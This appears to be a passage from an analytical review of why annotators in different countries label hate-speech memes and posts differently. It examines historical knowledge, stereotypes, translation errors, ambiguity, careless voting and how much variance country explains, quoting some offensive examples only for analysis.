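distance = average over the dimensions of (difference between the two scores)² ÷ variance of that dimension across countries

Dividing by the variance puts the dimensions on the same scale. If two countries are one standard deviation apart on all four dimensions, their distance is 1. It is also 1 if they are two standard deviations apart on one dimension and identical on the other three, because the squared difference of 4 is averaged over four dimensions. The index therefore doesn't show which dimensions two countries differ on, and it weights every dimension equally, regardless of its relevance to hate speech.

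The average distance between two randomly chosen countries would be about 2. The CREHate pairs without Singapore are unusually close, all below 0.5, while the pairs with Singapore are all at about the average distance or farther apart, so the data include no pairs in between.

The correlation of −0.66 between distance and agreement has a p-value of 0.039, but the ten country pairs are not independent, because each of the five countries appears in four of them. If Singapore's annotators were unusual for any reason, such as being recruited through a different website, all four of its pairs would have low agreement. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.91 to −0.05.

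Even if culture had no effect on labels, the most distant country on the index would have a one in five chance of also being the one whose labels differed most, as Singapore is. The correlation is therefore much weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. A better test would need countries spread more evenly across the range of distances. The 21 countries in D3CODE form 210 pairs and could provide such a test, though only for offensiveness.

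## History, politics and stereotypes that outsiders do not know

Values and norms affect how people judge a meme they understand, but understanding it often takes background knowledge. An annotator who has never heard of the event or stereotype behind a meme may see a harmless joke where others see an attack. Annotators who know about the same event can also give it different weight because of their countries' histories.

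Bui and colleagues use nine codes for historical and political context: Hindu–Muslim conflicts, communal violence (violence between religious or ethnic communities), colonialism, colourism, communism, antisemitism, discrimination against Latinos, the history of Germans, and political tensions. A separate theme, "non-existing stereotypes", covers memes that use a stereotype unknown in one of the two countries. The published share of 31% combines both themes, so it doesn't show which is more common.

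### The meme about New Year's Eve in Cologne

Only German annotators labelled the meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" as hate speech. The caption mentions no group or crime, so its hateful meaning depends entirely on what the viewer already knows.

On 31 December 2015, men sexually assaulted hundreds of women during the celebrations in Cologne, according to *New Year's Eve in Cologne* (2020), an article by the German broadcaster DW. Bui and colleagues cite about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences. Euronews' *victims speak out after nightmare new year in cologne* (2016) reported that police described the attackers as North African or Arab in appearance.

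Germany had taken in a very large number of refugees that year, and the attacks became a symbol in the debate about refugees. Deutschlandmuseum's *New Year’s Eve in Cologne* points out that most refugees had nothing to do with the attacks, but many Germans' attitudes towards them hardened and the anti-immigration party AfD gained support. *Germans Feel Significantly Less Secure and Seek Enhanced Protection*, a research summary from the Mannheim institute ZEW, reports that Germans' sense of security fell by about 5% for up to two years.

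To see an attack in the meme, a viewer has to make several connections:

1. "New year in Cologne" means that particular night, not just any party in the city.
2. Men assaulted and robbed women that night.
3. Police described the men as Arab or North African, and many people blamed refugees in general.
4. The meme is about someone from that group. The caption doesn't mention the group, so the viewer has to get this from the picture.
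5. "Just in time" means that this person has come to join in, which treats anyone from the group as a likely attacker.

A viewer who misses the first connection sees someone arriving in time for a party. One who knows about the assaults but not about the argument over refugees may see a tasteless joke about a crime. A viewer who makes all five connections still has to decide whether the joke demeans a group or mocks only the attackers.

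A lack of background knowledge is a good explanation for the labels in the other four countries. The attacks made international news, but the annotators saw the meme more than eight years later, and few people outside Germany would still connect the city's name with that night.

The German label may reflect the annotators' politics as well as their knowledge. About 70% of the German annotators described themselves as liberal or moderately liberal, and only 14% as conservative or moderately conservative. A panel with more AfD supporters might have known the same facts but considered the joke fair comment.

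One meme is also weak evidence. Bui and colleagues chose it as an illustration from about 90 memes on which one country disagreed with the other four, and a single vote could have decided the German label.

The study's figures on causes, including the 31%, cover only disagreements between the US and India, so they leave out the Cologne meme, its clearest example of annotators not knowing the history. A comparison of Germany with India might have produced a different share for history.

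### The same history with a different weight

One bicultural annotator, commenting on a meme, wrote that Americans find it "much more acceptable due to Cold War politics" to condemn Chinese communism as completely evil, and that this legacy did not affect India. The comment suggests that the Indian panel labelled the meme as hate speech and the American panel did not. Annotators in both countries surely knew that China has a communist government, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference. After decades of rivalry with communist states, an American may see the meme as ordinary politics.

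The comment may be right about the US, but it is less convincing about India, which has its own reasons for hostility towards China, including a border war in 1962. A better explanation might be that communism is a more ordinary political position in India, where communist parties have repeatedly won state elections in Kerala and West Bengal. Indians may therefore be less used to hearing communism described as evil.

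The UN does not count speech about states as hate speech, which makes some memes harder to label. When a meme treats "Chinese" and "communist" as the same thing, annotators have to decide whether it attacks the government or the people.

Most of the other history codes have no published examples. The table gives invented ones for four of them.

| Code | What an outsider may not know | Why people who know may weigh it differently |
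|---|---|---|
| Hindu–Muslim conflicts | That an image recalls a particular riot, or the partition of India in 1947 | Some fear that jokes lead to violence, while others blame one side |
| Colonialism | That British rulers claimed Indians could not govern themselves | A joke about "backward" Indians may repeat an old humiliation |
| Colourism | That darker skin can count against someone in the Indian marriage market | People who have experienced this may find a joke about skin cruel |
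| Antisemitism | Old myths about Jews, money and secret power | Germans and Americans may connect a joke with the Holocaust more readily than Indians do |

A violent history has no predictable effect on labels. It may make annotators stricter because they have seen what contempt can lead to, or more lenient because they take a side. A code such as "Hindu–Muslim conflicts" could therefore explain an Indian "hate speech" label as easily as a "non-hate speech" one. To test the explanation, researchers would have to predict the direction before seeing the votes.

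History can divide readers even when a post states the relevant facts. In one Australian post that Lee and colleagues quote, the writer accuses an Irish person of supporting their "pals" in the Provisional IRA and names two Australian civilians whom the group murdered. Readers can follow the accusation without having heard of the killings. Annotators have to decide whether the writer is attacking Irish people or supporters of terrorism, and Lee's team coded their disagreement as personal bias. Australians may share the writer's anger more easily because the victims were Australian.

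### How a meme uses a stereotype

*SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) defines a stereotype as a generalised belief about a category of people and records each one as a pair of a group and a trait, such as "Italian, gangsters". A statistical link between the two is not enough to make a stereotype. In the paper's example, data may associate women with both breast cancer and nursing, but only the link with nursing is a common stereotype.

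A meme can rely on a stereotype without stating it. Suppose a picture shows an East Asian father with the caption "A-minus? Pack your bags." Viewers who know the American stereotype about Asian parents being strict about school marks will see a joke about Asians. Viewers who don't know it will see only a joke about a strict father, and they have little reason to call it hate speech.

A bicultural annotator wrote that a meme using an Asian stereotype was offensive in the US, but that the stereotype was "non-existent in India". Indians may instead know the stereotype but connect it with a different group. Americans often use "Asian" to mean people of East Asian descent, whereas Indians are Asians themselves and may think of Chinese or Japanese people separately.

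Annotators can also know a stereotype without believing it or finding it offensive. An Indian annotator could recognise the stereotype in the joke about school marks and take it as a compliment. To show that unfamiliarity with the stereotype caused the disagreement, researchers would need evidence that fewer people in India know it, and one person's comment is weak evidence of that.

### Stereotypes known inside and outside a region

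SeeGULL is a dataset of English-language stereotypes about 179 national groups. Jha's team built it in three steps:

1. They gave language models two known stereotypes at a time and had the models produce more, which yielded 80,977 candidate pairs, including some about US and Indian states.
2. They ranked the pairs by how specific each trait was to a country, and kept the top 1,000 for each of eight world regions.
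3. Three people living in the region judged whether each pair was a common opinion in society. The instructions stressed that the question was not whether they agreed with it.

At least one annotator recognised 7,750 of the dataset's pairs as stereotypes, and all three recognised 1,171 of them. For the seven regions outside North America, the researchers also asked three people who identified with a group from the region but lived in North America. A few published pairs show how the answers could differ.

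| Stereotype | Recognised in the region (of 3) | Recognised in North America (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, gangsters | 3 | 3 |
| Indian, smell bad | 0 | 3 |
| Colombian, poor | 1 | 3 |
| Japanese, greedy | 2 | 0 |
| Iranian, cruel | 2 | 0 |

The Indian example is especially relevant to the memes. If it holds more widely, Americans would recognise a joke about how Indians smell as a familiar insult, while people in India, who may never have heard the stereotype, might just find it odd.

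However, panels of three are too small to establish this for any single pair. If half the people in each place know a stereotype, then about 3% of the time everyone on one panel will know it and no one on the other will, just by chance. Jha and colleagues also report that, for every region, at least 10% of stereotypes were common only outside it. They counted a stereotype as common when two of three annotators recognised it. At the same 50% awareness, two panels would differ on that test half the time. The study has no random-group baseline like the ones for the memes and posts, so we can't tell how much of the regional difference is real.

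The comparison also doesn't test the claim about the Asian stereotype, because Jha's team asked East Asians in East Asia and North America about stereotypes of East Asians, but didn't ask Indians.

### The same stereotypes in one language and two countries

*SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what the meme study needs, because people in each country judged stereotypes about nationalities from around the world. The dataset has 25,861 stereotypes in 20 languages, with annotators in 23 combinations of language and country. As before, a language model proposed pairs and three local people judged each one. The pairs also cover people from regions within countries, such as Corsica.

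For Spanish, Portuguese and Bengali, annotators in two countries judged the same pairs, which removes translation as an explanation.

| Language and number of shared pairs | Country | At least two of three recognised it | All three recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, 1,229 | Spain | 31% | 12% |
| | Mexico | 35% | 10% |
| Portuguese, 1,138 | Portugal | 45% | 22% |
| | Brazil | 75% | 28% |
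| Bengali, 650 | India | 36% | 10% |
| | Bangladesh | 88% | 44% |

Bhutani and colleagues take these gaps as evidence that stereotypes depend on place as well as language. The gap between India and Bangladesh is very large, but it may partly reflect how readily annotators call something a stereotype. At least one Bangladeshi annotator labeled 97.5% of the pairs as stereotypes, which suggests a loose standard and not just wide knowledge.

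Examples that go in opposite directions are better evidence, because a looser standard in one country can't explain them. All three Mexicans recognised a link between Guatemalans and being indigenous, and none of the Spaniards did. Two Spaniards but no Mexicans recognised a link between Filipinos and slaves. Mexicans would plausibly know more stereotypes about a neighbouring country. The published examples don't show how common such reversals are.

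Only 949 of the 9,251 distinct nationality stereotypes also appear in the English SeeGULL. The overlap is lowest for Tamil and Hindi, at about 5%. These figures probably exaggerate the difference between countries, because Bhutani's team counted only exact matches after translation, so "stingy" and "miserly" would count as different stereotypes.

### How offensive the stereotypes are

In both datasets, three people rated each trait on a scale from −1 ("not offensive") to 4 ("extremely offensive"). The raters for the English SeeGULL all lived in North America, so its scores don't show how people elsewhere feel. Bhutani's team used raters in each country. The share of stereotypes with an average score of at least 2 ("somewhat offensive") was 22.6% in Italy, 8.1% in Mexico, 6.9% in Germany and 1.8% among Hindi speakers in India.

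Each country's list contains different stereotypes, so these percentages can't be used to rank countries by sensitivity. Even within India, they range from 1.8% for the Hindi list to 6.1% for the Bengali list, a gap almost as large as the one between the Hindi and Mexican lists. The low Hindi figure also fits poorly with the meme study, in which Indians were among the strictest annotators. Either the Hindi list was unusually mild, or people who object to many memes don't necessarily find isolated words offensive.

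Another limitation is that the trait is rated separately from the group, so "smell bad" gets the same score whether it refers to Indians or the French, although the insult has a different history for each group.

Researchers could still use the datasets to help test the stereotype explanation. They could identify the stereotype behind each nationality meme, measure how many people in each country know it, and check whether annotators were less likely to label the meme as hate speech in countries where the stereotype is less well known. SeeGULL Multilingual covers Germany, Mexico and India, but has no annotators in the US or China.

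### Giving outsiders cultural notes

In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave outsiders background notes on Korean comments that native speakers had labelled offensive or not offensive. They counted an outsider's answer as correct if it matched the Korean majority, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that majority.

In a first study, two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany, judged 16 comments translated into English. They could use a dictionary but not a search engine. Each matched the Korean label on nine comments. Of their remaining 14 answers combined, six were wrong and eight were "I don't know". Both chose "I don't know" for a comment about the Northwest Youth League, a Korean organisation they had never heard of.

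Park and colleagues then had GPT-4o, a language model, search the web and write a short note about the references in each comment. The notes were supposed to give objective context without judging the comment. Three people from outside Korea judged 12 comments without notes and then the same 12 with them. Their accuracy rose from 22% (8 of 36 answers) to 61% (22 of 36).

This is a large improvement, but the final figure is not impressive. Seven of the 12 comments were offensive, so someone who called every comment offensive would have scored 58%. The initial 22% is below chance, probably because "I don't know" counted as a failure. Part of the gain could therefore come from people who became willing to guess. The study also had no control group that judged the comments twice without notes, so a second look may explain some of the change.

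GPT-4o improved from 67% to 92% on the same 12 comments. Naming only the country did not help in the two cross-country studies. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", its agreement with the Singaporean labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. In Bui's tests on the English memes, adding the country's name lowered GPT-4o's agreement with all five countries' labels by one to four percentage points. A country's name identifies whose judgement to predict, but adds no facts about the post. The contrast suggests that such facts help, but 12 hand-picked comments are too few to establish this.

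*Harm or Humor* (2026), a collection of jokes labelled for harm, let annotators look up unfamiliar terms and cultural references themselves. Since every annotator had this option, the labels can't show how many judgements the searches changed.

### Facts, attitudes and hints

One Korean comment called for people to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators". These collaborators were people who cooperated with Japan's colonial rule, and many Koreans condemn them. The outsiders labelled the comment offensive because of the words "root out", but its Korean label was "not offensive". Park and colleagues classify this as a difference in sentiment rather than knowledge.

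Giving annotators a note on the history could show whether their labels differ because they lack knowledge or because they hold different values. A German who learns who the collaborators were might compare them with people who helped the Nazis and stop objecting to rooting them out, in which case the cause was missing knowledge. Another might understand the history and still object to rooting people out, which would be a difference in values.

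The wording of the note can also give the outsider a strong hint about the Korean label, for example if it mentions that Koreans widely condemn collaborators. Some of the notes that Park's team prints describe a phrase as sarcastic or mocking. An annotator can use such a hint to predict Koreans' answers without changing their own opinion. This is useful for a moderator who has to apply Korean standards, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence about why people disagree.

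### Reminding people of what they already know

Annotators' backgrounds can affect their labels even when nobody gives them new facts. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, asked 104 people in the US and Canada to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before rating, 60 of them read about a fictional dispute and talked with a chatbot about their own experience, and the chatbot turned the conversation into a short first-person story. The other 44 rated the posts without these steps.

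People who had the conversation gave an average harm rating of 3.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 for the others (p = 0.029). A few minutes of reflection may shift ratings about as much as regional differences do, since this 0.34-point difference is nearly as large as the 0.4 points between the strictest and most lenient regions in D3CODE. However, D3CODE measured offensiveness and used different comments.

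Agreement also fell, from an alpha of 0.11 to 0.07. Munir and colleagues conclude that the conversation brought out different readings instead of pushing everyone towards the same one. That may be true, but both values are close to zero. Answers also became more varied, which could happen if everyone became stricter. Without the conversation, most ratings were in the lower part of the scale, so a general move upwards would spread them more evenly. The conversation may also have made people think the researchers wanted them to find harm.

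Experiments that give annotators cultural notes are hard to interpret because the notes can also affect people who already know the background. A note about the partition of India would inform many Americans, but it would also remind many Indians of what they already know, perhaps including their own family's history. It could bring American labels closer to the Indian ones while making the Indian labels stricter, so the gap might not shrink even if missing knowledge had caused part of it.

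Researchers would therefore have to measure the note's effect in each country separately. For the Cologne meme, the possible results would have different explanations.

| Effect of the note outside Germany | Effect in Germany | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More "hate speech" votes | No change | Missing knowledge caused part of the gap |
| More "hate speech" votes | A similar increase | The note makes people stricter in general |
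| No change | More "hate speech" votes | The note reminds Germans of the event, but outsiders give it less weight |
| No change | No change | People weigh the facts differently, or the note didn't work |

If nothing changed, the researchers would need to check whether annotators had understood the note, perhaps by asking them to explain the joke after labelling it. An annotator who mentions the assaults and the blame placed on refugees but still votes "non-hate speech" has the relevant knowledge and disagrees about whether the joke demeans a group. If an annotator still thinks the joke is about a party, they lack that knowledge, and the researchers can't infer anything about their values from the vote.

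## Translation errors, ambiguity and careless labelling

Annotators in two countries can also label a meme differently for reasons that have little to do with culture. The caption may change in translation, the meme or the definition may be unclear, or annotators may not pay attention. Researchers see only that the labels don't match, so they can't tell these problems from real differences of opinion using the labels alone.

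### How a caption changes in translation

A translation can be correct word for word and still make a caption more or less hateful, partly because the same word can be a stronger insult in one language than in another. Usman, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) trained people to label tweets in English, Urdu and Spanish for *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches*. They give the example of the Urdu word for "dog", which is a derogatory insult. Hindi speakers use the same word, *kutta*, in the same way. A caption that greets a friend as "dog" would become abusive if translated literally into either language.

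Translation can also change the target of a joke. In Mexico, the Spanish word *indio* usually refers to an Indigenous person and is often an insult, so a careless translation of "Indian" could turn a joke about people from India into an attack on a different group. Tone is even harder to preserve. English has one word for "you", while Hindi has three, from the respectful *aap* to *tu*, which can be intimate or contemptuous. The translator has to pick one, and the choice can make a joke friendlier or nastier than the original.

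In the meme study, Bui and colleagues publish only one comment about a language error. A bicultural annotator wrote that the meaning of a caption, once translated into Hindi, "can be reinterpreted". The comment doesn't give the other meaning, so it is unclear whether the force, target or tone had changed. But if Hindi readers could take the caption in a way that English readers could not, the two panels were judging different jokes, and their labels can't be used to compare how the two countries would judge the same one.

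Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, found many more examples. They translated 655 short English sentences, most with a gap for the name of a group, into Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models drafted most of the translations, and native speakers chose between them and edited them. Three native speakers per language then labelled the finished sentences, 16,415 in all, as hateful, non-hateful or nonsensical. About 5% turned out to be nonsensical because of translation errors or a poor fit with the local culture. (In the meme study, language errors explained 5.2% of the disagreements, but that is a share of disagreements and not of sentences, so the match is a coincidence.)

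Ng's team also asked the annotators about sentences that had caused disagreement or sounded odd. Some insults did not work in Indonesian. Some Thai slurs were not rude enough to make a sentence hateful, while some harmless sentences sounded very aggressive in Thai. In Tagalog, the tone of certain phrases was ambiguous without context.

Even native speakers from the same country disagreed about wording. The Indonesian annotators came from Jakarta and Surabaya, and *dan*, a common word for "and", seemed too formal in Jakarta but not in Surabaya. That alone would rarely make a harmless sentence hateful. But a caption that sounds natural to the person who checks it can sound stiff to some of the people who label it, which makes it less obvious that the caption is a joke.

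### Two rounds of checking

Two native speakers corrected each machine translation in Bui's study over two rounds. A mark between the top and bottom lines kept both halves of the joke in place. The guidelines told the speakers to reject a translation if it:

- distorted the meaning, or lost the tone or an important nuance;
- left out or mistranslated a key term or name;
- contained grammatical errors serious enough to make it hard to understand.

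These checks should catch most changes of meaning. They are less reliable for tone, because someone who has just read the English knows what the joke is supposed to be and may find it in the translation, even if an annotator in India who sees only the Hindi would not.

Two checkers may also be too few. The annotators in Ng's study agreed closely on whether a sentence was hateful (alphas of 0.77 to 0.90) but hardly at all on whether it sounded unnatural (0.05 to 0.13). They flagged few sentences as unnatural, which makes the low values less reliable. Still, a different pair of native speakers might well have objected to different captions.

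The definition of hate speech needed translating as well. Bui and colleagues translated the whole survey with Google Translate and had native speakers correct it. The definitions they gave to AI models in each language, which they also published, contain mistakes. The Hindi version leaves out "attacks" and mentions only insulting or discriminatory language. The German version literally describes communication that attacks or uses such language.

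The human annotators may have seen better wording. If they saw the same text, the Hindi version could have led some Indian annotators to think that any insult counted as hate speech. That would fit the bicultural annotator's remark that one meme was "insulting to the father". The effect is probably small, because the English definition also covers pejorative language without an attack.

### Why the memes contain no puns

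Wordplay was so hard to translate that the researchers had to remove it and review the translations again. Lee and colleagues quote an English post, "I hate jokes about 9/11 victims they always fall flat", which plays on two meanings of "fall flat". A German translator could write that the jokes fail, which is mild, or that the victims fell, which is cruel. Either way, German and American annotators would be labelling different texts.

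Removing puns was sensible, but it makes the memes less typical. Many memes rely on puns, which are a convenient way to hint at something the writer would rather not say openly. In a set of ordinary memes, translation errors would probably explain well over 5.2% of the disagreements. These errors would matter less on a platform where people mostly read posts in their own language, unless its moderators or software worked from translations.

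### Unclear memes and unclear rules

An annotator may hesitate because a meme has several meanings, or because its meaning is plain but the definition doesn't settle whether it counts as hateful. Bui and colleagues put both under "annotation ambiguity", together with random noise and personal preference. In their published example, the bicultural annotator who objected that interviewers are not a protected minority seems to have understood the meme, but the definition leaves unclear whether a job is an "other identity factor".

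Ng and colleagues decided in advance to treat abuse of unprotected groups, such as most professions, as non-hateful, so the sentence "Artists are parasites to our society" is not hate speech in their dataset. But the protected groups vary by country, because local experts drew up each list with the help of national laws. Only the Thai list includes vulnerable workers. An insult to domestic workers might therefore count as hate speech in Thailand but not in Indonesia.

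Individual votes could help tell these problems apart. If a meme is unclear, votes should be split within both countries. If the rule is unclear, each person's votes should be fairly consistent, so that someone who accepts a joke about interviewers also accepts one about artists. Careless votes should show no such pattern. The distinction matters because a clearer definition would fix an unclear rule but would not help with a meme that has two meanings.

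"I don't know" answers are another sign of ambiguity. In CREHate, the dataset of English posts, annotators gave this answer more often on posts that divided annotators within a country. They gave it least often on posts that everyone in a country called hateful, less often even than on posts that everyone called harmless. Lee and colleagues conclude that people feel more confident labelling a post as hate than as harmless. One reason could be that a slur is easy to recognise, while a post that looks harmless might contain a reference the reader has missed.

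These answers probably understate how unsure people were, because unsure annotators had a good reason to guess. In the instructions, the researchers encouraged annotators to choose "hate" or "non-hate" wherever possible, and warned that they might reject the work of anyone who repeatedly chose "I don't know".

### Sarcasm, quotation, swearing and missing context

Lee and colleagues define sarcasm as using words to mean the opposite of their literal meaning, mainly to mock someone or something. A reader has to notice the sarcasm and then work out whom it mocks. One British post reads "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?" The writer could be mocking gay people with the stereotype that they love glitter, or mocking someone else's complaint about people playing "the gay card". The writer could also be a gay person joking with friends.

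Lee's team coded the cause of disagreement as sarcasm, but missing context would explain it just as well. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without seeing the comment the writer was answering. If the cause was missing context, an annotator who votes "hate speech" may be mislabelling a defence of gay people.

Lee and colleagues mention EPIC, a 2023 collection of posts labelled for irony by annotators from Ireland, India, Australia, the UK and the US. Such a dataset could show whether people in some countries notice irony more often. To test whether this explains any of the disagreement about hate speech, researchers would need the same annotators to label the same posts for hate as well.

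Quotation causes a similar problem, because the hateful words may not express the writer's own view. Ng and colleagues include sentences in their dataset that quote an insult in order to condemn it, such as one that calls statements like "[group] are scum" deeply hurtful. These sentences are not hate speech, but a hurried annotator may react to the quoted words. AI models make more mistakes on them than on any other kind of sentence in the dataset. An annotator's country could matter when a post repeats a politician's words without quotation marks, because local annotators may recognise the quotation while foreign ones take it as the writer's own opinion.

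Swearing should matter less, because the CREHate instructions gave a tweet that swears at one man as an example of offensive speech that is not hate speech. But a swear word can still affect how hostile a post seems. Some people find swear words hurtful and others barely notice them, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this difference depends partly on cultural background.

Annotators may lack context because the rest of the conversation is missing, as when a post refers to "she" or "that book". This affects readers in every country equally, so it should mostly cause disagreement within countries. Annotators may also lack background knowledge that locals are more likely to have, which can cause disagreement between countries.

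The Singaporean post about gay sex in churches after the repeal of section 377A has both problems. A foreigner who looks up the law still has to guess whether the writer is ridiculing gay men, the churches, or people who predicted that the repeal would ruin marriages. Singaporeans can probably make a better guess because they know the public debate, but they haven't seen the rest of the conversation either.

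### Careless votes

Attention checks remove some careless annotators, but not all. Someone who chose "hate speech" or "non-hate speech" at random would pass the checks in the meme study about a quarter of the time, and the stricter ones in CREHate about 6% of the time. But two of the four checks in CREHate, and one in the meme study, state which answer to choose. Someone who followed these instructions and guessed everywhere else would pass a quarter of the time in CREHate and half the time in the meme study.

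Majority voting reduces the effect of careless labelling. If 90% of attentive people in a country would call a meme hateful, the majority of a five-person panel will label it "hate speech" 99% of the time when everyone pays attention, 98% when a tenth of the votes are coin tosses, and 93% when three tenths are. Carelessness therefore has to be fairly common before it changes many labels on clear items. It also makes little difference on divisive items, where the majority is already close to a matter of chance.

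Careless labelling can look like a cultural difference when it is concentrated in one country. That country's labels would match other countries' labels less often, but its annotators would also agree less with each other, which researchers can measure. In the meme study, Indian annotators agreed with each other slightly more than Mexican annotators did (alphas of 0.40 and 0.39). Yet Mexico's labels matched Germany's about as often as those of random groups did, while India's fell far below that level. Noisy voting alone is therefore a poor explanation for India's results.

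The case is less clear for CREHate. Singapore and South Africa have the lowest agreement of any pair of countries, and also the lowest agreement among their own annotators (alphas of 0.34 and 0.35). Noisier votes could explain some of the gap. But a low alpha doesn't prove carelessness, because attentive people in a diverse country may disagree more.

Fatigue could also affect countries unequally. CREHate annotators labelled posts in batches of 15, and the researchers expected a batch to take six minutes, or 24 seconds per post. Singaporeans supplied nearly 80 labels each on average and Britons about 20, so Singaporeans may have been more tired or more used to hateful language by the end. But a higher workload didn't always come with lower agreement. Americans labelled more than twice as many posts each as Britons did and still agreed with each other more.

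Bui and colleagues gave annotators in every country the same batches of memes. If the order within each batch was also the same, tired annotators would have reached the same memes last in every country, so fatigue would be less likely to create differences between countries.

Annotators may also misreport where they come from, since recruiters rely largely on what people say about themselves and pay only those who give qualifying answers. This usually makes cultural differences look smaller than they are. Suppose that 80% of Indians and 40% of Americans would call a meme hateful. If one in five "Indian" annotators were really American, the Indian figure would fall to 72% and the gap would shrink from 40 points to 32. The exception is when people who lie about their location also click at random, which adds noise to one country's labels.

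### Tests that separate these causes from culture

Back-translation is an inexpensive test for translation errors. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the Hindi caption back into English. If "Indian" comes back as "Indigenous", the target has changed. The method is poor at detecting changes in how offensive a word is, because a literal translation of "dog" comes back as "dog" even if the Hindi word is much ruder.

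Bilingual annotators can label both the original text and its translation, preferably several weeks apart and in random order, to detect changes in meaning introduced by translation. Comparing their labels with those of other groups helps to separate translation errors from other causes of disagreement.

| Who labels what | What changes | What a different label could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The same person labels the same version twice | Only the occasion | A lapse or a change of mind |
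| The same bilingual person labels the English and Hindi versions | Occasion and language | Also a translation error, or an effect of the language itself |
| Indians and Americans both label the English version | People and country | A difference between countries, or chance in who was on the panel |
| Indians label the Hindi version, and Americans the English one | People, country and language | Any of these causes |

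The meme study used only the last comparison. CREHate used the third, with other countries. Adding the third comparison to the meme study might not have been difficult, because Prolific is in English and many of the Indian annotators could probably read the English captions. But reading in Hindi may bring Indian norms to mind, so a bilingual annotator's stricter label on the Hindi version wouldn't prove that the translation is wrong.

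Bui's tests of AI models are a rough version of the bilingual comparison. When GPT-4o judged the Hindi memes instead of the English ones, its agreement with the American labels fell from 75.8% to 69.7%, but its agreement with the Indian labels rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%. If Indian annotators had voted differently because the Hindi captions meant something different, agreement with their labels would probably have risen more. The evidence is weak because GPT-4o may read Hindi text in images less accurately, and it may miss the same changes in tone that a literal translator would miss.

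Usman and colleagues had their English, Urdu and Spanish annotators label the same 510 tweets in English translation. Agreement across the three groups (kappa 0.79) was almost as high as agreement within them (0.80 to 0.83). This suggests that people with different native languages can apply a shared rule to a shared text. It doesn't show that culture is unimportant, because the groups had trained together and met regularly to settle differences.

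Relabelling by the same person tests for lapses. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide a label into four parts:

observed label = true label + difficulty of the item + annotator's lasting tendency + momentary lapse

They illustrate the last two with fact-checking. Someone with little medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D both times they see it, which is a lasting tendency. Someone who correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but later rejects the same claim, has probably had a lapse. You can't tell the two apart from a single label. For subjective tasks such as hate speech, Chew and colleagues extend the model so that the true label can differ from person to person.

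The rate of changed answers gives an estimate of how common slips are. If each answer has the same small chance *e* of being a slip, a person's two answers about the same meme will differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so someone who changes 10% of their labels slips about 5% of the time. This estimate will be too low if people remember their first answers, and too high if they change their minds after thinking about a meme again.

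More votes per item reduce the effect of chance. When 60% of people in both countries would call a meme hateful, raising the panel size from five to 25 cuts the chance that the two countries' majority labels differ from 43% to 26%. With 101 people per panel, it falls to 4%. But extra votes can't correct a translation error, because everyone who reads Hindi sees the same faulty caption. They would only make researchers more confident in a difference caused by translation, not culture.

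Another test is whether an annotator's reason supports the label. *EVADE* (2025) describes how this test was used in VariErr NLI, a dataset for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explained their labels, and in a second round people judged whether each explanation was valid. A label with a valid explanation counts as legitimate even if most annotators chose a different label.

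For hate speech, the second-round judges would check each explanation against the definition. The judges should come from both countries, since people in the two countries may also disagree about what is demeaning.

Most disagreements may remain after this kind of sorting. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared answers from AI models. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the items, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors. The share could differ for hate speech, especially when translation adds errors that no annotator can see.

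## How much of the disagreement is due to country

To measure the effect of country on labels, researchers have to separate it from differences between individuals and from chance in which annotators voted. Country explains little of why some people are stricter than others in general, but somewhat more of why they label particular memes differently.

### Countries compared with individuals

*Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (2018) analyzed 18,125 toxicity ratings that crowdworkers from 50 countries gave to the same social media comments. The differences between countries were highly significant, but individual raters differed more than countries did.

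Davani and colleagues put numbers on this with the D3CODE offensiveness ratings from 21 countries. They used variance decomposition, which treats each rating as a sum of several parts:

rating = overall average + region + country + person + comment + leftover

Country explained 2.9% of the variance in ratings, compared with 0.7% for region and 39.5% for individual annotators. The other 57% came from differences between the comments and from variation that none of these factors explain. If people in one country rate everything 0.2 points above the average for their region, that country's effect is +0.2. The 2.9% is the variance of these country effects divided by the variance of all the ratings.

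On the 0-to-4 scale, these shares imply that two people from the same country typically differ by almost a point in how strict they are overall, while two countries typically differ by about 0.3 points.

The figure for individuals is uncertain. When Saakyan and colleagues analysed the same ratings with a slightly different model, differences between people accounted for only about 22% of the variance. It isn't clear why the two results differ so much. Both analyses found that geography matters much less than individual differences, since grouping the raters into cultural zones explained only about 5% of the variation between people, or 1% of the total.

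The shares also depend on which items the researchers choose. Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019), in *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 comments and found that people agree more at the ends of a hate scale than in the middle. Davani's team took half of their comments from the middle of an earlier toxicity scale, which leaves more room for individual opinion. In Saakyan's models, the comments and their topics explain about 22% of the variance in D3CODE, while the posts explain about 53% in CREHate, the dataset of English posts. (One study used a five-point scale and the other a yes-or-no question, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.)

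A share of 3% or 4% can still matter to a company that collects many ratings. If it averages the ratings of 100 people per country, differences in individual strictness largely cancel out, and their contribution falls from 39.5 to about 0.4 on the same scale. The combined contribution of country and region stays at 3.6, because all 100 people have the same nationality.

### What the shares leave out

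The country share measures how strict each country is on average. It doesn't capture cases where countries object to different things, as in this invented example with two memes and two unanimous panels.

| | Meme 1 | Meme 2 | Share labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | hate | not hate | 50% |
| Country B | not hate | hate | 50% |

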